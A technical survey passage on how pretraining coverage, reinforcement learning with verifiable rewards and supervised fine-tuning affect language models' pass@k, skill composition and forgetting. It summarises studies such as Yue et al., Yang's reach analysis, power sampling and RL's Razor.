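Pretraining has no term for coverage, and developers judge it by the loss that it minimises, also called cross-entropy. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain why it produces coverage anyway. They replace the single worst ratio with a profile. For a data distribution D and a model π₀,

Cov(N) = the probability that D(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ≥ N, with y drawn from D

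Cov(N) is the share of the data's answers to which the model gives at most 1/N of their probability under the data distribution, so a lower value is better. Chen and colleagues prove that best-of-n with a number of samples proportional to N has a success rate at most roughly Cov(N) below that of the data distribution, and that for some tasks it cannot do better.

Cross-entropy, like the forward KL divergence from the data, depends on the average of the log ratio, while Cov(N) depends on how often the ratio is large. The two measures can therefore rank models in opposite orders. Suppose one model underestimates the probability of every answer by a factor of e², or 7.4, and another gives 90% of answers the right probability but underestimates the rest by a factor of e¹⁰, or 22,000. The first has a KL divergence of 2 nats and the second only 1. Yet a few dozen samples from the first will usually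 include any answer that is common in the data, whereas the second will almost never produce a tenth of the answers.

Next-token training tends to rule out models of the second kind because their logarithmic loss is high. Suppose a model gives 5% of the answers less than a thousandth of their proper probability. Each of these answers adds at least ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, to the loss, which raises the average by 0.35 nats. Overestimating the other 95% can lower the average by at most 0.05 nats, because probabilities sum to one. Given enough data, a model that matches the data better will have a lower loss, so training will favor it. This argument applies to answers of any length.

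Cross-entropy depends on length because small errors at every token add up. Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task and found that the KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to the length of the answers, while coverage stayed the same. Based on KL divergence alone, one would have expected longer problems to need exponentially more samples, but they did not. During training, the KL divergence kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted pass@N better than KL divergence did, and the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence was not the best one to sample from.

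The two measures can differ greatly, even in a simple case. Suppose one answer in a thousand is "yes" and the training set has 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that none of them is a "yes", in which case the best-fitting model gives "yes" a probability of zero. Its KL divergence is then infinite, even though it leaves out only 0.1% of the answers.

Chen and colleagues base their theory on three assumptions: the training data contain good answers, some model in the class can match the data exactly, and pretraining and post-training draw their prompts from the same distribution. They show that coverage is necessary for best-of-n, but acknowledge that the minimal conditions for RL remain unclear. In practice, no one can measure the coverage profile of a real corpus, because it depends on the true probabilities of the texts.

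### Pretraining and RL in a chess model

Measuring how the amount of pretraining affects later RL requires repeating both stages many times, which is too expensive with large language models. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess instead. They pretrained transformers of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 52 billion tokens of human games from the website Lichess, written only as moves in a vocabulary of 81 tokens. SFT then taught the models to list some possible continuations of a position before choosing a move. Finally, they ran GRPO on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 if the model found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. They repeated the RL stage for 36 combinations of model size and pretraining length, using models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters.

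Models with lower loss on held-out human games before any post-training had higher pass@1 after RL, with a rank correlation of −0.93 at the smallest amount of RL compute and −0.99 at the largest. The loss predicted performance just before RL less well. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster during RL. Each tenfold increase in RL compute added a roughly constant amount to pass@1, and this gain had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of the pretraining token count. Model size mattered less. The relationship did not hold on easy puzzles, where strong models had little room to improve.

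Shen and colleagues also asked how to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. When the budget was small, nearly all of it should go to pretraining, because extra RL could not make up for a weak pretrained model. As the budget grew, the best share for RL rose, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. These results are for pass@1. RL barely changed pass@16 in the larger models, and additional pretraining often improved it more than the same amount of RL.

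Shen and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that cross-entropy can be misleading, but the two studies compared different sets of models. Shen and colleagues compared models pretrained at enormously different scales, using one kind of data and one SFT recipe. Across that range, lower loss probably goes with better coverage. Chen and colleagues found the discrepancy among checkpoints on a single task, mostly at large N. Shen and colleagues also found that pretraining loss was more weakly linked to pass@k than to pass@1.

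Chess has exact rewards and a tiny vocabulary, so the numbers will not carry over to language. But the same pattern appeared when Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, and ran RL from 14 pretraining checkpoints. Measurements taken after SFT may also predict how well a model performs after RL. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) found that a chess model's accuracy, hallucination rate and reasoning quality at that stage all helped to predict its later performance.

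### A few bits per episode

Even when a run finds successes, it gets very little information from them. At a success rate of p, a pass/fail reward conveys −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average. This is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.08 bits at 1%, and 0.00002 bits at one in a million. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that pretraining supplies about 3 bits per token for most of its duration. An attempt at a hard mathematics problem can take more than 10,000 tokens, so RL supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token. On long agent tasks, it supplies perhaps a hundredth of that. An RL run with 1,000 updates of 512 attempts each receives at most 512,000 bits (64 kilobytes) in total, yet runs of about that size can greatly improve a model's performance.

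Trial and error is much less puzzling when the base model already produces some good answers. The reward only has to pick these out from the others, and the update then reinforces all of their tokens. If the base model succeeds on a prompt with probability p, conditioning it on success changes its distribution by a KL divergence of log2(1/p) bits, which is 2 bits at a 25% success rate and 6.6 bits at 1%. Learning English from reward alone would take far more. On this account, RL needs few bits because pretraining has supplied the rest, and it should fail where the starting success rate is very low, as the learning-time calculation also predicts.

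The bits also differ in value, because a reward always concerns the task at hand, while much of what a model learns in pretraining is detail such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative concedes this, but its best guess is that RL succeeds by learning narrowly. One DeepMind agent, for example, was superhuman at Go but could not play noughts and crosses against a child. The Initiative therefore predicts that models will gain fewer unplanned abilities as developers rely more on RL. That may be right, but RL's success is poor evidence for it, because good coverage would explain that success whether or not the gains were narrow.

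The count of bits is only an upper limit on what the model can learn from the reward. The model may learn less than the reward conveys, and partial credit can convey more than one bit. The limit doesn't apply to how much the updates disturb the weights, because even an uninformative batch can move millions of parameters through noise. RL therefore adds few facts because the reward carries few bits, but the model can still lose facts it already knew.

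### Searching where the model seldom looks

If RL depends on good answers that the base model already gives, then the base model also limits what RL can achieve. Researchers disagree about how strict this limit is in practice, but ordinary RL does little to get around it, because it samples from the current policy and relies on good answers turning up. Deliberate exploration instead rewards the model for trying something different.

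This requires a measure of difference that suits text, where any two answers are likely to differ in wording. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, take it from the model's own internal activity. They average the last layer's activity over all the tokens of an answer to get a vector h, and give the answer a bonus of

hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ

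Here Σ on the left is a matrix, the sum on the right runs over the answers in the group, and λ is a small constant. The bonus is low when the vectors of other answers point in the same direction as h. Suppose a group has three answers with vectors of length one, two of them identical and the third at right angles to both. With λ close to zero, the two answers with identical vectors get a bonus of about 0.5 each, and the third gets about 1. Tuyls and colleagues add a multiple of this bonus to the usual reward in GRPO. The rewards then differ even when every answer in a group fails, so the group still changes the model.

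They tested the method on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, with three sets of mathematics problems. Plain GRPO raised pass@k for small k but pushed it below the base model's for large k. The bonus kept pass@k at or above the base model's for large k but slightly reduced it for small k. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, 80 samples from the model trained with the bonus did as well as 256 from the one trained without it. On another of the sets, its answers were also less probable under the base model, whereas plain GRPO had moved towards answers that were already likely under the base model.

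Exploration based on novelty still depends on pretraining, because a model needs good representations to tell a new approach from a meaningless one. In a separate test without training, Tuyls and colleagues used the same measure to choose a varied subset from a large pool of answers before checking them. For most models, this found a correct answer in fewer checks than random choice did, with the largest gains on the hardest questions. It failed when they generated the pool at a high temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities, probably because incoherent answers then looked like new ideas. It also did not help the weakest models, and sometimes made their results worse.

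## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or make existing ones reliable?

Some researchers hold that ordinary RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, because it learns from answers that the model already samples. On this view, pass@1 rises, while pass@k at large k stays level or falls. Others hold that RL can also enable the model to solve new problems, so that pass@k rises at large k too.

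### What counts as a new ability

The base model already gives every answer some probability, so in the strictest sense RL can never add an ability. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar argument, that RL never introduces token choices outside the base model's distribution and so can only improve the selection among them. But this sense of "ability" is too broad, because it includes a proof that the base model would write once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts.

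A usable definition of ability needs a limit on the number of attempts, because random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* and ask what a model solves within a realistic number of samples, such as 128 or 1,024. Other researchers ask whether the trained model can combine familiar skills in ways it never saw in training. A model can gain a new ability by the second definition without gaining one by the first.

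### Early doubts in machine translation

The suspicion that RL mostly sharpens existing abilities predates today's reasoning models. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German-to-English translation network with a reward based on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a human translation. Its test score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the run with a reward of 1 for every output, good or bad, the score rose almost as much, to 30.72.

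A constant reward has an average gradient of zero, but each update still raises the probability of the token just sampled. That token is usually one to which the network already gave a high probability, so the distribution tends to become more peaked. Choshen and colleagues suspected that this peaking, which can improve BLEU by itself, accounted for much of the gain. Centring the reward normally helps, but when they subtracted a baseline that brought the expected reward to zero, the network stopped learning.

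Choshen and colleagues also simulated the choice of a single token from a vocabulary of 30,715, starting from the probabilities of a real translation model. The reward was 2 for the best token, 1 for the ten tokens that started out most likely, and 0 for the rest. RL made the best token the most probable one within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps. In the real translation model, when the right token was not already first, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time. They concluded that RL was likely to help only where the pretrained model was already nearly correct.

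### Base models that overtake their RL versions

Yue and colleagues asked the same question about RLVR. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The RL versions did better at small k, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. With a 32-billion-parameter model on the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the base model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128.

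The gap widened during training. The table shows results from a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, tested on Omni-MATH problems left out of the run's training data.

| Training steps | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Pass@k only counts solved problems, so two models with similar scores could be solving different ones. Yue and colleagues therefore listed which problems each model solved. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 and the RL version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On about fifty programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the RL version solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved. They also measured how probable the RL model's answers were under the base model. The answers resembled the more probable part of the base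 model's own output, but they tested only two problems this way.

None of the training changes tested removed the effect. Six RL algorithms gave much the same result. Sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 8 helped a little at large k. A KL penalty with β = 0.001 hardly changed pass@1 but gave a much lower pass@128 than training without a penalty, the opposite of what would happen if the penalty preserved variety. The gap also remained when the RL model's sampling temperature was raised until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, so reduced randomness alone does not explain it.

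Distillation, which is SFT on answers written by a stronger model, did raise the whole curve: a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers beat its base model at every k. A network of that size could therefore learn to solve more problems, and Yue and colleagues attributed the difference between distillation and reinforcement learning to where the answers came from.

Later experiments on small models often show the same pattern. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) isolates 29 school-level problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model's most likely answer got wrong before RL and right afterward. The base model solved all 29 when sampled 64 times per problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL on a 14-billion-parameter model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. That drop is small, equivalent to one problem on a 30-problem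 test.

### Lucky answers and rare successes

These comparisons depend on pass@k being a fair measure of what a model can solve. On mathematics problems the automatic check covers only the final answer, so a model can get credit despite faulty reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Guessing also favours the base model, because its wrong answers vary more. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts by a 4-billion-parameter base model and 8.0 by its RL version.

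Yue and colleagues checked for lucky answers by reading the reasoning on problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the RL version for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for five of six, and the RL version for four of six. The same crossover appeared in programming, where a wrong program seldom passes all the tests by luck. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the crossover, though it may inflate some of the scores at large k.

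Rare successes are harder to deal with. The next table gives the chance of finding at least one for a single problem.

| Success rate per attempt | pass@64 | pass@256 | pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47% | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 23% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 10% |

Whether RL seems to add an ability or sharpen an existing one can depend on k, the number of attempts each model gets at a problem. Suppose RL raises the success rate on a problem from 0.01% to 50%. At k = 256, the base model would almost always fail every attempt, so the improvement would look like a new ability. With 100,000 attempts, the base model would almost certainly solve the problem too, and the same improvement would look like sharpening.

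An average over problems can also fall even when RL has added abilities, because losses on some problems can outweigh gains on others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that RL let the model solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. As training continued, the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems, so total pass@256 still fell. Some of the newly solved problems were probably chance successes, since the base model might have solved a few of them in another 256 attempts.

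### Answers that run out of tokens

Every test also limits the length of an answer, and a model that is still reasoning when it reaches the limit scores zero. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) works out how much of RL's gain comes from finishing in time. It compares twenty released RL models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with the models they started from. All the starting models already wrote out long reasoning before answering, which they had learned largely through distillation.

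At a given token limit, pass@1 is the share of answers that finish multiplied by the share of finished answers that are right. The change in pass@1 then splits into two parts:

finishing = (change in finishing rate) × (RL model's accuracy when finished)

reliability = (starting model's finishing rate) × (change in accuracy when finished)

For example, suppose the starting model finishes 60% of its answers and gets 70% of those right, for a score of 42%. After RL it finishes 90% and gets 75% of those right, for a score of 67.5%. Of the 25.5-point gain, finishing accounts for 22.5 points and reliability for 3. This split depends slightly on the order of the calculation, because Yang counts the part of the gain that comes from both changes together as finishing.

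Yang then takes a third part, reach, out of this total. Let U be the problems on which the starting model finishes eight attempts and gets all of them wrong, and U′ the problems on which the RL model does so. With n problems in all,

reach = (Σ p_RL over U − Σ p_start over U′) / n

where p is each model's success rate on a problem. The subtraction is there because eight attempts often miss. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time fails all eight attempts 43% of the time. Even two identical models would therefore each seem to solve problems that the other could not, but their reach would average zero.

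When the limit was 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing made up 82% of the change. Sixteen of the twenty RL models had trained at limits that their starting models rarely reached. At those limits, reliability added an average of 3.2 points on physics problems and finishing added 0.2. Reach added an average of 0.3 points on the main physics set, and at most 2.1 points for any model on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the RL model had solved a physics problem, and confirmed only five after sampling again or reading the solutions. In many of the others, the starting model solved the problem when it had more attempts.

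The starting model's wrong answers show that reliability is partly a matter of carrying through steps the model can already state. In a random sample of problems that the starting model solved one to four times out of eight, language models reading the answers identified 26 steps that decided whether an answer was right. All 26 also appeared in the starting model's attempts, but for 17 of them, its wrong answers stated the step without carrying it through.

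Yang's strict definition of reach tends to keep the figure low. If the starting model never solves a problem but leaves even one of its eight attempts unfinished, any gain on that problem counts as finishing or reliability. Yang measured how much such problems contributed to the total gain in a second round of sampling, which covered sixteen of the twenty pairs. They accounted for about a tenth of the gain for the thirteen RL models whose starting models rarely reached the token limit, and about a third for the three trained at tighter limits. Even with 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved fewer than half of the problems in this group that the RL models got right. Distillation had already widened what these models could solve, so the results are weaker evidence about RL on a model straight out of pretraining.

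### Prolonged training

ProRL (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, is the best-known case for the view that RL expands what a model can do. Its premise was that the RL runs may have been too short. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* credits ProRL with showing that more RL steps could expand the range of problems a model solves, but reports that after thousands of steps, the gains shrank and the model stagnated or began to get worse.

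*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes how to keep such long runs going. Training sometimes stalled or collapsed, and the remedy was to reset the optimiser and to make the current model the new reference for the KL penalty. The formula for the tilted distribution shows what such a reset can do. If training reached the optimum each time, tilting π* again by the same reward would give

π₀(y) exp(r/β) exp(r/β) / Z′ = π₀(y) exp(2r/β) / Z′

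where Z′ is the new normalising constant. A reset therefore has the same effect as halving β. At β = 0.1, a correct answer that one round lifts from one in a million to about 2% would reach 99.8% after a second. Both rounds only reweight the base model's answers, yet by most practical tests the result would be a new ability. The calculation assumes that training finds the answer in the first place, which is the difficult part.

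Yang independently tested ProRL v2, a later version trained for 3,000 steps on data that included science problems. Its physics gain at its own limit of 8,000 tokens came entirely from finishing more attempts. But it accounted for two of the five verified wins, and it reliably solved three problems that its starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, while the reverse never happened. If problems with unfinished attempts counted as unsolved, its reach would be 6.7 points, well above that of any other model checked. This gives some support to the idea that long training expands what a model can do, but across all the recipes, Yang found almost no relation between the number of steps and reach.

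Stronger reports that RL adds abilities come from studies of agents, which act over several turns and receive feedback from their surroundings. *KARL* (2026) reports that RL raised the best score in k attempts for every k tested, and that the trained agent solved some tasks it had always failed before training. Yue and colleagues had suggested that interaction over several turns might overcome the limit they observed.

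### The model that RL starts from

The effect of RL also depends on the model's pretraining data. These data are secret for most open models, so for *Echo Chamber* (2025), Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues pretrained their own models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters. They included three sets of worked solutions in the mathematical text, each in a recognisable format, two written as code and one in ordinary language. They then ran RL on GSM8K and tracked which format the models' answers used.

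The models settled on a single format within one pass through the training problems, which was also when pass@1 rose most. In one run, 62% of the answers before RL used the first code format and 28% used the second. After RL, nearly all used the second, which was more accurate. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the first format in pretraining, the model began with a similar split but settled on the less accurate format, and its overall accuracy fell. The 1-billion-parameter models usually settled on ordinary language instead, even where it had been the rarest format before RL.

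This is strong evidence that RL amplifies patterns from pretraining, but RL did more than choose a format. A model pretrained on only one set of solutions still improved, and training on GSM8K improved results on harder problems too. In the experiment with all three formats, pass@64 fell towards the end of training. A tenfold larger KL penalty kept pass@64 stable and left pass@1 about the same, which contrasts with Yue and colleagues' result with a weak penalty.

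Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, argue that much of the sharpening comes from SFT. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. They then compared RL alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by RL from each checkpoint, using school-level mathematics problems.

After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%, and from about 10 billion tokens onwards it matched SFT followed by RL. Applied directly to a checkpoint, RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32. In the standard sequence, SFT raised pass@32 considerably, and the RL that followed lowered pass@32 slightly. Bansal and colleagues suggest that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same problems, so the model had little left to discover through RL.

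They also tested the models on six general benchmarks outside mathematics. SFT lowered the average score by four to eight points, while RL left it essentially unchanged. Averaging an RL update and an SFT update at every step preserved the model's scores on the general benchmarks. It also gave the highest pass@32 of any method that used one example solution per problem, but a lower pass@1 than RL or SFT alone.

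The expansion had limits. Some runs from the earliest checkpoints failed, depending on the random seed. Direct RL was less effective on the harder MATH problems until Bansal and colleagues added 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining. Enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters did not increase the gain from RL. SFT alone beat RL on pass@8 and pass@32 when it used about 23 example solutions per problem instead of one.

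Sharpening can appear without SFT, contrary to Bansal and colleagues' claim. Yue and colleagues applied RL directly to pretrained models in their mathematics experiments and still found the crossover, as did Zhang and colleagues. The range of k may explain part of the difference. Bansal and colleagues stopped at k = 32, where RL models are often still ahead. Their checkpoints also started with low scores, which left room for pass@32 to rise. And the pretraining data for the Qwen models used in many of the other studies may have included many worked solutions, which would have had some of the effect of SFT.

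### Can sampling alone reproduce the gain?

If RL only sharpens a model, a better way of sampling from the base model might do the same job. Karan and Du tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025). They sample from the power distribution,

π_α(y) = π₀(y)^α / Σ π₀(y′)^α

where α is greater than 1 and the sum runs over all possible answers. This is a tilted distribution in which the reward is the model's own log-probability and β = 1/(α − 1). It needs no training and no outside judgement of the answers.

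Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature because it depends on how an answer will continue. Suppose a model starts an answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A there are ten equally likely continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. After B, one continuation has a probability of 90%, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. Lowering the temperature can raise the first token's probabilities to the fourth power, which favours A by 84% to 16%. If power sampling raises the probabilities of whole answers to the same power, answers that start with B get 99% of the total.

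Computing this exactly would require a sum over all possible answers. Karan and Du instead regenerate parts of an answer repeatedly and accept or reject each new version according to its probability. They report that their single-attempt results match, and sometimes beat, those of a leading RL method. *Power-SMC* (2026) makes the procedure 7 to 40 times faster and matches or beats the original in 13 of 16 comparisons.

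Zhang and colleagues tested whether power sampling could explain RL's gain on harder problems. They mainly used Qwen3-4B-Base and trained an RL version of it directly with GRPO. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, RL raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling gave no consistent improvement on AIME over ordinary sampling or over always taking the most likely token. On MATH-500, an easier set, it recovered 18% of RL's gain. On AIME, where answers are long, it also nearly doubled the share of responses that gave no final answer or ended in repetition. Highly probable text is often repetitive, so the model's own confidence is a poor substitute for a reward.

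In the main experiment, the base model and the RL model read the same text at every step. If they agreed on the most likely next token, the program sampled from the base model. If they disagreed, it used the RL model's choice. They disagreed at only about 4% of positions, but pass@1 rose to 18.4%, an increase equal to 90.5% of the gain from RL.

| Method, 120 AIME problems | pass@1 (%) | Share of RL's gain |
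|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 0% |
| Base model, first word "Alright" | 13.2 | 35% |
| Same, with the base model's top choice wherever the two disagree | 14.7 | 51% |
| RL model's choice wherever the two disagree | 18.4 | 90.5% |
| RL model | 19.3 | 100% |

The RL model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word recovered 35% of the gain. The base model evidently had abilities that its usual openings did not bring out. The RL model's later word choices mattered more, adding another 5.2 points, and simple rules could not reproduce their effect. The RL model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at certain kinds of places cut its pass@1 to 4.5%. Three quarters of the replacements in a set of successful answers were ordinary changes of wording.

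Replacing 4 per cent of the tokens may be a larger change than it sounds. The combined answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the RL model supplied about 250 per answer, and the program had to run it at every position to decide which tokens to replace. Each replacement also changed the text that the base model continued from, and the combined answers were almost twice as long as the base model's own.

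The combination lost less variety than the RL model did. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of the problems, against 61.4% for the RL model and 61.6% for the base model, though its lead over the base model was within the margin of error. The RL model's low pass@256 therefore understates what its choices contribute. Zhang and colleagues do not take this as evidence of new reasoning, since the base model might have found the same solutions with enough attempts.

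### Skills made of familiar steps

The two positions are hardest to tell apart when a problem requires many steps, each of which the base model can often do. Suppose a model gets each step right 30% of the time, independently of the others, and RL could raise this to 90%.

| Steps | Base pass@1 | Groups of 16 with a success | Base pass@256 | pass@1 at 90% per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 78% | nearly 100% | 81% |
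| 5 | 0.24% | 3.8% | 46% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 0.009% | 0.15% | 35% |

When a task takes ten steps, the base model almost never succeeds in 256 attempts, while the trained model succeeds in about a third of single attempts. By the usual test, this is expansion. But RL has only made each step more reliable, so someone who looks at single steps would call the same result sharpening.

A model trained with RL only on ten-step problems would almost never succeed, so it would have little to learn from. It could learn from two-step problems, and the improvement would carry over to longer problems if the model uses the same skills there. Several experiments suggest that it does. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) describes training on chains of three functions, where each function's output is the next one's input, and testing on unseen chains of four. SFT alone gave an accuracy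 of about 5%. Another 300 training steps of RL raised this to 42.6% when the RL problems were chains of three, but only to 14.8% when they were single functions. The model therefore also had to learn how to connect the steps, which the calculation above leaves out.

A similar effect appears in larger models. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins pairs of existing problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. On unseen three-part problems, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy after RL on these pairs, compared with 40% after RL on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%.

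A model needs the individual skills before RL can teach it to combine them. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter model that learned the individual skills by SFT and then had RL on combined problems reached 37% on the hardest test of new combinations. A model that had SFT directly on combined problems reached 10%. If a problem takes ten steps and the model has a one-in-a-million chance of getting one of them right, perfecting the other nine still leaves a success rate of one in a million. The model would be just as unlikely to solve shorter problems that include that step, so RL would need help from new data or from a method that searches more widely.

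In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied how such combinations develop in models playing Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After RL, the models solved problems with more numbers than in training and used tree shapes they had not seen. They mastered balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on some of the lopsided trees. Pass@k alone would not have revealed these differences between tree shapes, because it records only whether an answer was right.

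### Larger models

The measurements in these studies come from models of up to about 32 billion parameters, and many from models of 4 billion or fewer, so they may not hold for the largest models. In Yang's study, four of the five models with at least 7 billion parameters had higher reach than any smaller model, but part of the difference came from how the automatic checker treated the form of the models' answers.

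Frontier models proved open mathematical results in 2026, so language models can reach results that nobody had written down. The proofs do not show which stage of training made this possible. Pretraining may already have made each step likely, RL may have made long chains of such steps reliable, and repeated attempts with a proof checker may have found what a single attempt would have missed. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test the same model on the same problems before and after RL, with the same tools and enough attempts to detect a rare success.

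## How much reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning forget

Researchers measure forgetting by comparing a model's performance before and after training on tasks that the training did not target. Both RL and SFT have caused large losses in some experiments and almost none in others. In the best-known direct comparison, RL caused much less forgetting than SFT.

### Counting what a model loses

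A benchmark average can hide forgetting. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly both before and after training, it may have lost 12 answers and gained 12 others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore counted the questions that a model got right before training and wrong afterwards. On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are only lucky guesses that did not recur. With k options and accuracies of a before training and a′ after it, they subtract

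(1 − a)(1 − a′) / (k − 1)

With four options, this removes 3 of the 12 losses, which is probably too few. A model that knew the same 60 answers throughout and guessed the other 40 afresh each time would also score about 70, but an average of 7.5 of its right answers would become wrong by chance.

Harmon and colleagues tested nearly 30 combinations of model and training method on 12 benchmarks. When developers had trained a base model to reason, forgetting was low overall but moderate for factual knowledge and large for questions about culture. Gains were large in maths and logic. RL and SFT gave similar results, so the researchers pooled them. But these were released models whose developers had used different data and different amounts of training, so the similar results are only weak evidence that the two methods have similar effects.

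Some of the losses came from the form of the answers. Models that had been pretrained further on code might answer a question about a US president and then add a block of code, which made the answer hard to extract. Lambert describes a more extreme case, in which a model learned to navigate city streets using compass directions and then had to use left and right. RL raised its accuracy per step on the left-and-right version from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT lowered it to 1.3%. Lambert concludes that SFT destroyed the model's spatial reasoning, but a model that could still reason about space and just kept using compass words would score just as badly.

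### The alignment tax

RL did not always appear to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. People preferred the new model's answers, but its scores on several standard benchmarks fell. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few solved examples in each prompt.

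| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | SFT, then RL | SFT, then RL with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an alignment tax. Their remedy, shown in the last column, was to mix pretraining updates back into RL. They maximised

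E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ E[log π(z)]

where π_SFT is the model after SFT, z is a piece of text from the pretraining corpus, and γ sets the weight of the added term. Each update then also trains the model to predict ordinary text. This recovered most of the losses, and people liked the resulting answers about as much as before.

A stronger KL penalty worked less well. In tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even raising β to 2, a hundred times the default, did not restore the SQuAD and DROP scores, and it sharply reduced the reward. This fits the earlier point that training computes the penalty only on sampled prompts. OpenAI's prompts came mostly from customers, who seldom asked for reading tests like those in SQuAD.

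### RL and SFT at equal gains

InstructGPT's RL model had already been through SFT, so its losses came from both stages. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) applied RL and SFT separately to the same model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already post-trained. They taught it one new task at a time: mathematics, chemistry questions, or calling software tools. For RL they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. For SFT they used the same prompts with worked answers from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry, keeping only answers that reached the correct result.

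Six benchmarks unrelated to the new tasks measured forgetting. They covered common sense (HellaSwag and Winogrande), general knowledge (MMLU), truthfulness (TruthfulQA), following instructions (IFEval) and programming (HumanEval).

Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of passes through the data. A single run of each method would have proved little, since a model trained by any method at a low learning rate can keep its old skills just because it has learned almost nothing new. They plotted each model's accuracy on the new task against its average on the old ones and drew a curve through the best trade-offs, known as the Pareto frontier. A model on this curve can do better on the new task only by doing worse on the old ones.

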